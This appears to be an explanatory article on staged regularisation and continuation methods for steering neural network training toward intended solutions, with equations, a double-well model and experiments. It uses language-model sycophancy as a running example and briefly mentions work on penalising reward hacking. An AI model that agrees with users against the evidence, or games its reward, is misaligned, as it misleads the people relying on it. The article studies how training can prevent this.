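# Staged regularisation schedules for steering models toward intended solutions

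## What a staged schedule is meant to achieve

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Many settings usually fit the examples about equally well, but some give poor results on inputs that the examples did not cover. Developers therefore often add a regulariser, which is a term in the training objective or a change to the training procedure that favours some ways of fitting the data over others. A staged schedule changes the regulariser or its strength at chosen points in training. It is meant to bring the network to the behaviour the developers want and, ideally, to keep it there after the regulariser is removed.

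### The training objective

The training loss L(θ) measures how badly the network fits the examples when its parameters have the values θ. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction; the learning rate η sets how far. With a scheduled regulariser R(θ), the quantity to minimise at time t becomes

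L(θ) + λ(t) R(θ).

λ(t) is the penalty weight. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use an objective of this form with a single λ in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In much of their work, R measures how much a network's answer depends on a concept it should ignore. They note that a finite λ need not enforce the rule exactly, because a reduction in training loss can outweigh some penalty.

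Weight decay is the most familiar regulariser. Here R is half the sum of the squared parameters, so each step of gradient descent shrinks every parameter by a small fraction. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, switch it on and off while training language models. Their update for a weight matrix W is

W(t+1) = (1 − η(t) λ(t)) W(t) − η(t) U(t),

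where U is the ordinary update from the optimiser, and λ(t) has a fixed positive value between a start step and an end step and is zero elsewhere. At the end step the shrinking stops and training goes on. That moment is the release.

### Two solutions to one training set

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and rewards the true answer. The user states a view with every question and is right 950 times. The intended solution, or way of fitting these data, is to answer from the evidence. Another solution is to agree with the user every time, which amounts to sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). The two solutions give different answers only on the 50 questions where the user is wrong.

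A common training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rewarded answer, averaged over the examples. A model that guesses scores 0.69 nats. A model that always puts 95% on the user's view scores 0.20 without using any evidence, so this simple rule removes about 71% of the loss from guessing. A model that answers confidently and correctly from the evidence scores close to zero.

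If the raters instead reward agreement on the 50 questions where the user is wrong, agreeing with the user earns the reward every time, and answering correctly no longer does.

| Solution | Raters reward the true answer | Raters reward agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the user | 95% rewarded, loss 0.20 | 100% rewarded, loss near 0 |
| Answer from the evidence | 100% rewarded, loss near 0 | 95% rewarded, loss 0.20 |

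A staged schedule has a different task in each column. Let R equal 1 for a model that always agrees and 0 for one that answers from the evidence. When raters reward the truth, the intended solution already has the lower loss at λ = 0, so a temporary penalty only has to help training find it. When raters reward agreement, the penalty has to exceed 0.20 before the intended solution has the lower loss, and once the penalty is released, the sycophantic solution has the lower loss again. The intended solution can then survive only if gradient descent doesn't find a path from it to the sycophantic one.

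The sycophantic solution has the lower loss whenever raters reward agreement on more than half of those 50 questions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a toy task in which a single number, s, determines whether correction or agreement is favoured. A model judges whether a user's one-digit sum is right. It earns a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and s for accepting it, where s varies between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. Agreeing with a wrong sum therefore earns more reward than correcting it only when s is above 1.

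Real models add two complications. First, a large network could agree by default and memorise the 50 exceptions. It would match the intended solution's training loss but still be sycophantic on new questions, so a lower loss for the intended solution helps but doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. Second, it may be unclear which column real data belong to. Fel and colleagues studied a preference-training stage that makes the open model OLMo 3 more sycophantic, although a judge model flagged fewer than 1% of the training examples.

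### Simple cues and the case for acting early

Agreement with the user is a shortcut solution because it relies on a cue that predicts the label in training but not in general. In medical imaging, a chest drain can be such a cue, since doctors often treat a collapsed lung with one and it shows up on the X-ray. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier on 576 images with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither, then tested it on all four combinations. Its score on the worst combination was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced data. Nothing in the first training set distinguished the disease from its treatment, a problem researchers call underspecification.

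One likely reason a network would settle on the cue rather than the evidence is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data earliest, and small language models learn pairs of adjacent words before longer sequences and nested brackets. Copying a view stated in the prompt is probably easier to learn than weighing evidence.

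Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also give a statistical argument for why a "simple but misaligned" solution could lead for a while over a "complex but aligned" one. It comes from Bayesian inference, in which each solution has a probability given the data. After n examples, the negative logarithm of a solution's probability is, up to a shared constant and smaller terms,

n ℓ + c log n,

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and c is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The simple solution is therefore more probable as long as

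(c_complex − c_simple) log n > n (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex).

The left side grows slowly and the right side grows in proportion to n, so the complex solution eventually overtakes the simple one if its loss is lower. With the example's loss gap of 0.20 and an illustrative complexity gap of 10, this happens at about 280 examples. If raters reward agreement, however, the simple solution also has the lower loss, so the complex one never overtakes it. The formula describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the link between the two as a hypothesis.

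The reason to apply a penalty early is that the model learns the shortcut first. Once the shortcut has reduced the loss from 0.69 to 0.20, little error remains to push the model towards a harder solution. Penalising agreement from the start would preserve that error until the model had learned to use the evidence. The developer could then perhaps remove the penalty.

### Three basic schedules

The first schedule constrains the model early in training and then releases it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, tried this on a language model with 270 million parameters. Early in training, they cut the learning rate to a quarter for the parts of the upper layers that determine which earlier words to attend to. They restored the normal rate once the lower layers had matured by a fixed measure, between 3% and 12% of the way through training. Final perplexity, a measure of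 how uncertain the model is about the next word, fell from 26.80 to 26.30. Disabling the slowed parts at the end of training raised perplexity by 17.4, compared with 146.1 for the same parts in the ordinary run. The short constraint therefore still affected the model at the end of training, although the study compared performance and internal structure, not an intended solution with a shortcut.

A practical reason to release a penalty is that it can reduce accuracy on the main task. Release may also happen unplanned, if a later developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data) without the penalty.

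A second schedule adds the constraint late, typically after someone has noticed the unwanted behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) takes this approach in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. It adds penalties for particular bad habits at different steps, and removes some penalties and restores them later.

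The nearest test of timing on a large model comes from Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions about videos without using the order of events. Xu measured the shortcut as the share of answers that stayed the same after the frames had been shuffled. Without a penalty the share jumped from below 0.8 to about 0.91, mostly between steps 16 and 24. Xu then resumed training from three checkpoints with the same penalty for 50 steps each:

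- Starting before the jump, the share fell to 0.60.
- Starting during the jump, it fell only to between 0.74 and 0.78.
- Starting after the jump, it stayed at roughly 0.78 to 0.88.

This favours applying the penalty early, but 50 steps is a short trial. In a longer run with the penalty at the same strength, the shortcut formed, peaked at about 0.89 and then fell to 0.67. A late penalty may therefore still work, but slowly.

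The third schedule gradually raises or lowers the weight. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026), which studies a lightweight form of fine-tuning, raises the weight of a rank penalty linearly over 200 steps and varies when the increase begins. Starting at step 50 preserved the model's earlier abilities better than starting at step 400, though even the later start preserved them better than using no penalty. The paper still recommends some task training first, because a rank penalty at full weight competes strongly with the task early in training.

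*DRIVE* (2026) compares the two directions using a KL penalty, which penalises a model for giving output probabilities that differ from those of a reference model. Lowering the penalty's weight from 1 to 0 during fine-tuning gave better results on three language models than raising it from 0 to 1. The proposed explanation is that the early updates are the largest, and a later increase in the penalty cannot fully correct the drift they cause. If the weight falls slowly enough, the schedule resembles a continuation method, which solves an easy version of a problem and tracks the solution as the problem gradually changes into the real one.

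However, regularising early is not always best. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) gave small networks a task that they could solve either by memorising combinations or by learning the underlying rule. With the same total weight decay, applying it in the middle of training gave 85% to 91% accuracy on new combinations, while applying it early gave 10% to 15%, which is chance level. In a related sweep, moving the start of the weight decay window from step 0 to step 100 raised average accuracy from 15% to 61%. So the simplicity argument is a reason to act before a shortcut has settled, but it does not determine the right step at which to do so.

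### A lasting effect or a delay

The harder question is what happens after the constraint is released. One prediction is that the model keeps the intended solution however long training continues. The rival prediction is that the constraint only delays the unwanted solution.

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, describe two possibilities. In the first, solutions form two stable clusters, and a strong enough intervention moves the network from one to the other, where it stays. After a weaker intervention, the network remains in its original cluster and further training removes nearly all of the effect. In the second, the separation between clusters does not matter, because some later development in training destroys whatever structure the early intervention created. They did not claim to know which possibility is right, and expected the answer to vary by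 task and architecture.

In the question-answering example, a lasting effect is more plausible if raters reward the truth, because nothing in the loss then favours a return to pure agreement, though the model could still memorise exceptions. If raters reward agreement, every example in which the user is wrong pulls the model towards the sycophantic solution once the regularisation is relaxed. The effect then lasts only if there is a ridge in the loss that gradient descent cannot cross in the remaining training.

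Testing a model when the regulariser is removed is not enough to determine whether a staged schedule has worked. Arefin and colleagues applied weight decay to a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the first 44% of training. When they removed it, the model's loss on held-out text was 0.26 nats worse than that of a model trained without decay. The two losses became equal only at 73% of training, and the model that had used decay finished about 0.03 nats better. So the effect of a temporary regulariser can change sign long after its removal. But these results measure overall loss, and two models with the same loss can still differ in how they treat a mistaken user.

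As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have released a constraint on a large model and then checked, over a long stretch of further training, which solution the model uses. Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Xu tracks a shortcut in a large model but does not test a release, which the pretraining experiments do include, though without tracking a shortcut. Fel and colleagues reduced sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters while largely preserving their other abilities, but their results are for models trained with the penalty in force.

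### Who is asking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes these questions in its *Learning Theory* research agenda. It asks which training conditions "reliably select for specific attractors", meaning the end states towards which training tends. The conditions it lists include learning-rate schedules and the order of the data. AISI also asks whether intervening at critical moments is enough or whether developers need control throughout training. Finally, it asks how quickly models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning, and whether anyone can prove a limit on that rate.

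AISI also funds work on the optimiser itself. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford on Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimiser intended to make the outcome of training more predictable. The project will examine whether this predictability gives practical control, including the ability to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. The awards date from early 2026, and Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced its researchers' grants from the same fund on 19 February.

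De Luca and Silverstein (2022), in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI*, introduced ECD. Standard momentum methods behave like a ball rolling downhill with friction. ECD removes the friction and keeps the total energy constant. In the simple version that Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, present, the parameters move like a body whose mass grows as the loss F falls, so it slows down and lingers where the loss is low. After enough chaotic motion, the probability of finding the network at parameters θ should be proportional to

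(F(θ) − F₀)^(−a d/2),

where F₀ is a guess at the lowest achievable loss, d is the number of parameters and a sets how strongly the probability concentrates on low losses.

This formula depends on the present loss and not on the route taken, which is a problem for staged schedules. If the motion mixes fully after the penalty is released, the theory predicts that the penalty should delay the outcome but leave no lasting effect. The formula also gives two equally good regions probability in proportion to their size, which tends to favour simple solutions with broad basins. Steering with ECD would probably require a lasting change to the loss, or stopping before mixing is complete.

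It is unknown whether large networks mix in this way. Language models use an attention mechanism to relate words to one another, and Silverstein and colleagues found that rotational symmetries in this mechanism obstruct ECD. Adding random, untrained biases broke the symmetry and made ECD competitive with a leading optimiser at 124 million parameters. *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the first analytical study of ECD, covers problems with a single parameter.

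## Continuation methods: following a solution from an easy problem to the real one

A schedule that lowers a penalty gradually is a continuation method. Numerical analysts have long used such methods on problems that are too hard to solve directly. The mathematics gives conditions under which a solution to the easy problem can be followed to the real one. For a staged schedule, these are conditions under which the intended solution remains after the penalty is removed.

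### The equation for a moving minimum

A homotopy H(θ, s) joins two objectives. It equals the easy objective at s = 0 and the real one at s = 1, and it changes smoothly in between. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization*, describe the standard procedure: minimise H at s = 0, then raise s in steps and minimise again at each step, starting every search from the previous answer. A penalty that falls from λ₀ to zero has the form

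H(θ, s) = L(θ) + (1 − s) λ₀ R(θ),

with release at s = 1. A curriculum fits the same scheme if s controls which examples the network sees.

Let θ(s) be a minimum of H for a given s. The gradient with respect to the parameters is zero there:

∇H(θ(s), s) = 0.

This holds at every s along the path, so the derivative of the left side with respect to s is also zero:

∇²H · dθ/ds + ∂(∇H)/∂s = 0.

Solving for the movement of the minimum gives

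dθ/ds = −(∇²H)⁻¹ ∂(∇H)/∂s.

∇²H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how strongly the objective curves in each direction. Luo, Walker and Hanebeck call this the Davidenko equation in *Gaussian Homotopy Optimization with Predictor–Corrector Path Tracking and Deterministic Sampling*. Their algorithm uses it to predict where the minimum will be after the next change, then corrects the prediction with Newton's method. For the penalty schedule, the last factor is −λ₀∇R. The minimum moves because the penalty's pull on it gradually weakens, and a given change in pull moves it furthest in directions where the objective curves least.

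The equation only makes sense while the Hessian has an inverse. As long as it does, the implicit function theorem guarantees exactly one smooth path of stationary points nearby. Suppose that at some value s* the curvature in one direction falls to zero, and let y measure position along that direction. After rescaling, the slope near this point typically looks like

y² − (s* − s).

Before s*, the slope is zero at the minimum, y = √(s* − s), and at the top of a neighbouring barrier, y = −√(s* − s). These two points approach each other and merge at s*. Beyond s*, the slope is positive everywhere nearby, so there is no minimum to follow, and gradient descent moves the state to another part of the landscape. Mathematicians call this a fold or saddle-node bifurcation.

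Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, notes that the fold is the generic case when nothing forces the original path to continue. Symmetry can instead produce a pitchfork, in which the old minimum becomes unstable and two new minima branch off on either side. A small disturbance then determines which one the state follows.

Neural networks usually have singular Hessians because many changes to the parameters leave the output unchanged, which is harmless. Alexander's simplest case is a two-layer linear network with fixed output weights. With m hidden units and d inputs, it has (m − 1)d flat directions, or 990 out of 1,000 for 100 units and 10 inputs. A little weight decay gives these directions some curvature and makes the minimum unique again. A singular Hessian in a network is therefore not enough to show that a solution is about to vanish.

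A state can also leave a minimum that still exists if the landscape changes too fast. *Time-variation in online nonconvex optimization enables escaping from spurious local minima* (Ding, Lavaei and Arcak, 2019) gives an example with two minima, the worse at −2 and the better at 1. The landscape slides from side to side by b sin t without changing shape, and a parameter called inertia sets how slowly the state responds to the slope. Starting in the worse minimum with b = 5, the state stayed there at inertia 0.1 and crossed to the better minimum at 0.3. At 0.8 it followed neither. Doubling b to 10 made it cross even at 0.1. So whether a schedule is too fast depends on how quickly gradient descent can follow the changes.

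### A double well with a penalty

A one-dimensional example makes the possible outcomes of a release concrete. Let a single number x stand for the model, with loss

L(x) = (x² − 1)² + ax.

The first term has two equally deep wells, at x = 1 and x = −1, and the second term makes one deeper than the other. The well near 1 represents the intended solution, and the well near −1 represents the shortcut. When a is positive, the shortcut has the lower loss, as it does when raters reward agreement with a mistaken user. The penalty is (λ/2)(x − 1)², and the schedule lowers λ to zero.

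The slope of the penalised loss is 4x³ − 4x + a + λ(x − 1), and its curvature is 12x² − 4 + λ. At λ = 4 the curvature is nowhere negative, so there is only one minimum, at x = (1 − a/4)^(1/3). That is a safe place to start. From there the equation for the moving minimum becomes

dx/dλ = (1 − x) / (12x² − 4 + λ).

The right side is positive, so x drifts towards the shortcut as λ falls. How far it drifts depends on the tilt.

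With a = 0.2, the minimum starts at 0.983 and ends at about 0.974, where the loss is 0.197. The shortcut, at −1.024, has a loss of −0.202. (The tilt makes this loss negative, but only differences matter.) Between them the loss rises to 1.005 near x = 0.05, so the barrier to leaving the intended solution is about 0.81. Gradient descent without noise stays at the intended solution indefinitely, although the shortcut has the lower loss.

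With a = 1.6, the minimum starts at x = 0.843 and at first moves by 0.018 per unit of λ. By λ = 0.2 it is at 0.62 and moving 24 times as fast. At λ ≈ 0.14 and x ≈ 0.57, the curvature reaches zero and the minimum merges with the top of the barrier. The state then slides to the shortcut at x ≈ −1.13, which moves to −1.16 as the penalty falls to zero.

The tilt that separates the two cases can be found by setting the slope at λ = 0 to zero, which gives 4x − 4x³ = a. For positive x, the left side is largest at x = 1/√3, where it equals 8/(3√3) ≈ 1.54. If a is larger than this, the real loss has no minimum near the intended solution, so no schedule, however slow, can keep the state there after release.

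Below the threshold, this example does not need a slow schedule. The penalised minimum always lies to the right of the surviving one, so even a sudden release leaves the state in the intended basin, and the outcome depends only on the final landscape. In a real network, the path can curve through many dimensions, so a sudden release could leave the state in the wrong basin. Gradual release can help in that case, but only if the intended minimum still exists at the end of the schedule.

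The example also shows why a late penalty may have to be stronger than an early one. At a = 1.6, the intended minimum exists for any λ above 0.14. But once the state has reached the shortcut, raising λ back to 0.2 does not move it, because the shortcut is still a minimum too. The shortcut disappears only when λ exceeds about 2.10. At a = 0.2, it disappears when λ exceeds 1.13. A temporary penalty above that value moves the state to the intended minimum, where it stays even after the penalty is removed.

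Training adds noise, since each step estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. Suppose the noise is equally strong everywhere, with strength D, and small compared with the height B of the barrier. The average time to cross is then approximately

T ≈ 2π / √(L″(x₀) |L″(x₁)|) × exp(B/D),

where x₀ is the minimum and x₁ the top of the barrier. Hendrik Kramers derived this formula in 1940 for chemical reactions. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η training steps. The important part is the exponential: doubling the height of the barrier squares that factor. With D = 0.02, three tilts give three different outcomes.

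| Tilt a | Intended minimum after release | Barrier | Average time to escape | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | x ≈ 0.974 | 0.81 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | kept |
| 1.2 | x ≈ 0.786 | 0.10 | about 300 | slowly lost |
| 1.6 | none | none | no barrier to cross | lost at once |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the middle case lasts about 30,000 steps on average, so the intended solution would very probably still be present in a test a thousand steps after release. The top row is technically a delay too, since with unlimited time the state would spend most of it in the deeper well. However, that delay is around 10¹⁹ steps, which is longer than any training run.

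The state takes time to move away even after the minimum has vanished. With a = 1.6, the slope near x = 0.58 is only 0.06, so the state needs about five units of time, or 500 steps, to cross this nearly flat stretch. The crossing would take longer if a were closer to the threshold. A developer who saw the model linger there could wrongly conclude that the minimum still exists.

Noise also makes the timing of the release matter, which it does not in the noiseless example. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, D is roughly proportional to the learning rate, which usually falls during training. The penalty raises the barrier, which for a = 1.2 is 0.40 high at λ = 1 and only 0.10 after release. Keeping the penalty until the learning rate has fallen should therefore protect the intended solution while the noise is strongest. This prediction comes from a model with one parameter and uniform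 noise, whereas gradient noise in a network varies with position and direction in parameter space.

### Smoothing and graduated optimisation

Most of the theory of continuation in optimisation concerns a different easy problem, a blurred copy of the real one. Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at each point with an average over its surroundings:

L_δ(θ) = E[L(θ + δu)],

where u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and δ sets the width of the blur. A large δ averages away narrow dips and leaves the broad shape. Graduated optimisation starts with a large δ, finds a minimum, and follows it as δ shrinks to zero.

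Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *On the Link between Gaussian Homotopy Continuation and Convex Envelopes*, give a reason for choosing this kind of blur. The ideal easy problem would be the convex envelope, the largest convex function that lies everywhere below the original (*Exponential convergence for a convexifying equation and a non-autonomous gradient flow*, 2010). A convex function has no separate valleys where a search can get stuck, and the envelope has the same lowest value as the original. *A Theory of Local Matching* (2016) adds that every global minimum of the original is also a global minimum of the envelope.

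Computing the envelope is usually intractable. Luminita Vese found an equation that gradually turns any function into its envelope by lowering the function wherever it curves downwards and leaving the rest unchanged. The equation has no closed-form solution. Mobahi and Fisher replaced its abrupt switch between lowering and not lowering with a smooth one, then took the best affine (linear plus constant) approximation. This gives the heat equation, whose solution is the original function smoothed with a Gaussian.

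The optimality holds only for an approximation around the function that is zero everywhere, and Gaussian smoothing, unlike Vese's equation, does not always produce a convex function. Mobahi and Fisher also note that continuation has no general guarantee of reaching the global minimum.

What they can offer instead is a bound. Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, show that the loss at the end of the path is at most

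w₁ f† + w₂ √C,

where f† is the minimum of the smoothed objective and w₁ and w₂ do not depend on the function. C measures how much fine, rapidly varying detail the function contains. The bound assumes that a continuous path exists, which is certain if the determinant of the Hessian never reaches zero along it. In other words, it assumes that there is no fold.

A guarantee of reaching the global minimum needs stronger assumptions. Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, define a class of functions they call σ-nice. Their blur averages over a ball of radius δ in place of a Gaussian, and a function belongs to the class if it meets two conditions at every δ:

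- When δ halves, the minimum of the blurred function moves by at most δ/2.
- Within a distance 3δ of that minimum, the blurred function is σ-strongly convex, which means that its curvature is at least σ in every direction.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point and set δ to half the diameter of the search region.
2. Run stochastic gradient descent on the blurred function, keeping within 1.5δ of the starting point. Each step measures the gradient at a randomly displaced point, so the algorithm never has to compute the blur itself.
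3. Stop when theory guarantees that the result is within δ/4 of the blurred minimum.
4. Halve δ and repeat from the new point, until δ is small enough for the accuracy required.

Together, the two conditions keep the search within a strongly convex region around the current minimum, where gradient descent reliably finds that minimum. At the end of a stage, the state is within δ/4 of the current minimum, and halving the blur moves the minimum by at most δ/2. The next stage therefore starts within 3δ/4 of the new minimum. The new blur is δ/2, so the strongly convex region extends to 3δ/2, twice as far as necessary.

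The algorithm needs on the order of 1/(σ²ε²) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the lowest possible loss with high probability. This is because each halving of δ roughly quadruples the number of steps in a stage, so the last stage, where δ is proportional to ε, takes most of the steps.

The class is restrictive. It excludes the double well with a = 0.2, because at δ = 0.5 the blurred minimum is near −0.90 and the required convex region would extend past x = 0, where the blurred function still curves downwards. Hazan and colleagues ask whether a weaker condition would be enough.

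### Continuation in neural networks

Hazan and colleagues also tried the method on a network with 30 hidden units that classified handwritten MNIST digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often stalled in narrow valleys with a relatively high loss. A blur of δ = 7 removed these valleys, and the full algorithm, starting from that blur, made faster progress and found a much better solution. This is an early result, and the network is tiny by present standards.

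*Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) argues that the noise in stochastic gradient descent smooths the loss without any deliberate blurring, and that this smoothing increases with the learning rate and decreases with the batch size. Training with a falling learning rate would then be an implicit form of graduated optimisation. If so, almost every training run already follows a continuation schedule, and a scheduled penalty adds a second schedule to it.

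*Convergence Analysis of Homotopy-SGD for Non-Convex Optimization* (Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues, 2020) covers homotopies of any kind, including a falling penalty. The algorithm raises s by a small amount, runs a fixed number of steps of stochastic gradient descent, and repeats. Raising s by Δs increases the excess loss, the gap between the current loss and that of the tracked minimum, by at most a constant times Δs. Each gradient step then shrinks the excess by a constant factor, down to a floor set by the noise. If the increments are small enough, the state stays close to the minimum throughout. If they also shrink exponentially, the expected excess loss falls exponentially to near the floor.

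The shrinking step relies on a local version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least 2μ times the excess loss, for some positive constant μ. This condition is weaker than the strong convexity that Hazan and colleagues assume, and it allows flat directions, so it suits networks better. But the analysis also assumes that a connected set of minima runs all the way from the easy problem to the real one, and the double well violates this assumption at a = 1.6. A developer can therefore use the analysis to work out how slowly to release a penalty if the intended solution survives, but not to establish that it will survive.

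Pathak and Paffenroth (2025), in *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods*, handle folds with pseudo-arclength continuation, which measures progress by distance along the solution curve instead of by s. At a fold, where the curve turns back on itself, the method keeps following it by letting s decrease for a while. In the double well with a = 1.6, the curve turns back at λ ≈ 0.14, runs along the top of the barrier until λ ≈ 2.10, then turns again and descends to the shortcut. Following the curve therefore also leads to the shortcut, but without a jump.

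They tested the method on MNIST digits shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. One homotopy changes the network's activation function gradually from linear to non-linear, and another changes the brightness of the images. For a one-layer classifier, the results were:

| Training method | Homotopy | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, a standard optimiser | none | 0.780 | 0.675 |
| Continuation in fixed steps | activation | 0.814 | 0.59 |
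| Continuation in fixed steps | brightness | 0.827 | 0.53 |
| Pseudo-arclength | activation | 0.834 | 0.53 |
| Pseudo-arclength | brightness | 0.772 | 0.731 |

The best run gained 5.4 percentage points over Adam, and one run did slightly worse. The gain was smaller on an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, where test loss fell from 0.0422 with the better Adam run to 0.0398. The tables don't report the spread between runs, and the tasks are far from modern practice. The results support the claim that continuation can help a small network reach a better minimum, but they don't test whether it selects one solution over another that fits the training data equally well.

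In *Neural Stein critics with staged L²-regularization*, Repasky, Cheng and Xie (2022) start with a strong penalty and then lower it. They train a network to detect where a statistical model differs from data, with a penalty on the size of the network's output. They prove that a large penalty makes early training behave like a simpler, well-understood method, and in their experiments the staged penalty worked better than a fixed one. In their problem the ideal output at penalty weight λ is f*/λ, where f* is the same function for every λ, so the penalty changes only the scale of the answer. Sycophancy is a harder case because the penalty and the training loss can favour different answers.

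### Lower loss and the intended solution

All these guarantees concern the value of the loss. Hazan and colleagues measure success by the excess over the global minimum, Mobahi and Fisher bound the final value, and Gargiani and colleagues bound the distance in loss from the tracked minimum. The guarantees therefore apply equally to any two solutions with the same loss, and a method that reliably finds the lowest loss will not return an intended solution whose loss is higher.

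Smoothing the double well shows this exactly. Gaussian smoothing turns its loss into

x⁴ + (6δ² − 2)x² + ax + constant,

which is convex once δ² is at least 1/3. For any positive a, the single minimum then lies on the shortcut's side of zero. With a = 0.2 it is at −0.37 when δ² = 1/3, and as δ shrinks it moves smoothly to −1.024 without meeting a fold. Graduated optimisation works perfectly here, and it delivers the shortcut. The convex envelope points the same way: between −1 and 1 it is the straight line ax, with no dip at all near the intended solution.

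The falling penalty led to the opposite well on the same loss because the two methods start from different easy problems. Blurring the loss adds no information, whereas the penalty (λ/2)(x − 1)² specifies which well the developer wants. In a language model, a smoothing schedule cannot supply that information, so it would have to come from a regulariser that distinguishes answers based on the evidence from agreement with the user.

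If the two solutions have equal loss (a = 0), smoothing favours neither. The blurred minimum stays at x = 0 until δ² falls below 1/3, then splits in a pitchfork bifurcation, and noise determines which well the state enters. A temporary penalty is most useful in this case because it steers the state to x = 1, and a barrier of height 1 keeps it there after the penalty is removed. When the intended solution has the lower loss (a < 0), smoothing and the penalty lead to the same well.

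The difference in aims also changes what counts as a failure. Dunlavy and O'Leary (2005), in *Homotopy Optimization Methods for Global Optimization*, looked for a minimum anywhere at each value of the homotopy parameter instead of following a single path. Ding and colleagues derive conditions under which a moving landscape shifts the state from a poor minimum to the best one. Such a jump to a lower loss is an improvement in optimisation, but a developer trying to hold an intended solution with a higher loss has to prevent it, and would need conditions that keep the state where it is.

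## Experiments that switch a regulariser on or off during training

In the double well, the effect of a temporary penalty depends on which minima exist after the penalty is removed. Researchers cannot map the loss of a real network in that way, so they switch a regulariser on or off at different points in training and compare the finished networks. The earliest experiments, from 2017 to 2019, used small image classifiers. Work from 2025 and 2026 has qualified their conclusions and extended the question to language models.

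### Weight decay and data augmentation in image classifiers

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, tested whether it matters when a regulariser acts. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, gave similar results. The regulariser was either weight decay or data augmentation (random cropping and mirroring of the training images). When they tested one, they kept the other on throughout. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the data, with another 50 when the regulariser started very late. In the main runs the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch.

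They varied the timing in three ways:

- They regularised from the start and then stopped. Stopping after about 100 epochs left test error near 5%, about the same as regularising throughout. All-CNN even did slightly better when they stopped at epoch 75.
- They trained without the regulariser and then switched it on. Weight decay from epoch 50 onwards gave a test error of about 7%, compared with 5% when it was on from the start.
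- They regularised only during a window of 50 epochs. For weight decay, the earliest window gave almost the full benefit. Data augmentation helped about equally at any time.

In the removal experiments, training loss fell to nearly zero regardless of when regularisation stopped. All the networks therefore fitted the training images, and the timing affected which of the many possible fits they reached.

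Golatkar and colleagues tracked the weights to check whether the network was already stuck in a minimum by epoch 100, which would explain why later changes to regularisation made little difference. They found that it was still moving. The overall size of the weights changed considerably after they switched weight decay off, and also changed after they switched it on late, but test accuracy stayed about the same. A two-dimensional projection of the training paths showed that removing weight decay at epoch 25 or 50 sent the network to a different region from removing it at epoch 75 or later. They concluded that early regularisation steers the network into a region with many similarly good solutions, and that it matters little which of these it reaches.

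The falling learning rate complicates this conclusion because it weakens every late change. The table shows the gains for ResNet-18 from a window of weight decay, compared with no weight decay. The last column, calculated from the learning-rate schedule, gives each window's share of the total learning rate summed over 200 epochs.

| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in test accuracy (percentage points) | Share of total learning rate |
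|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1.92 | 78% |
| 25–75 | 1.39 | 37% |
| 50–100 | 0.24 | 17% |

The first window gained eight times as much as the last, with less than five times the learning rate. The middle window kept most of the benefit with less than half the learning rate of the first. So the falling learning rate probably explains part of the timing effect but not all of it. Golatkar and colleagues tried a constant learning rate to test this, but test error was almost twice as high and the result was inconclusive. A schedule that cut the learning rate tenfold every 60 epochs gave the same pattern as the main runs, but it also leaves only a quarter of the total learning rate after epoch 50.

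The same arithmetic limits what the experiment can show about lasting effects. Switching the regulariser off at epoch 100 leaves less than 5% of the total learning rate, so the network has little opportunity to lose the gain. Applying the regulariser from epoch 0 to 50 is a better test because it leaves about 22%, and the gain persisted in that case.

Although the experiment shows that timing affects accuracy on familiar data, it does not show which cues the network used, and this further limit matters more for steering. The CIFAR-10 test images come from the same source as the training images, so a shortcut works on both. If most ships in the photographs are on blue water, a network that relied on the water could reach 5% error, and so could one that recognised ships.

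### Critical periods

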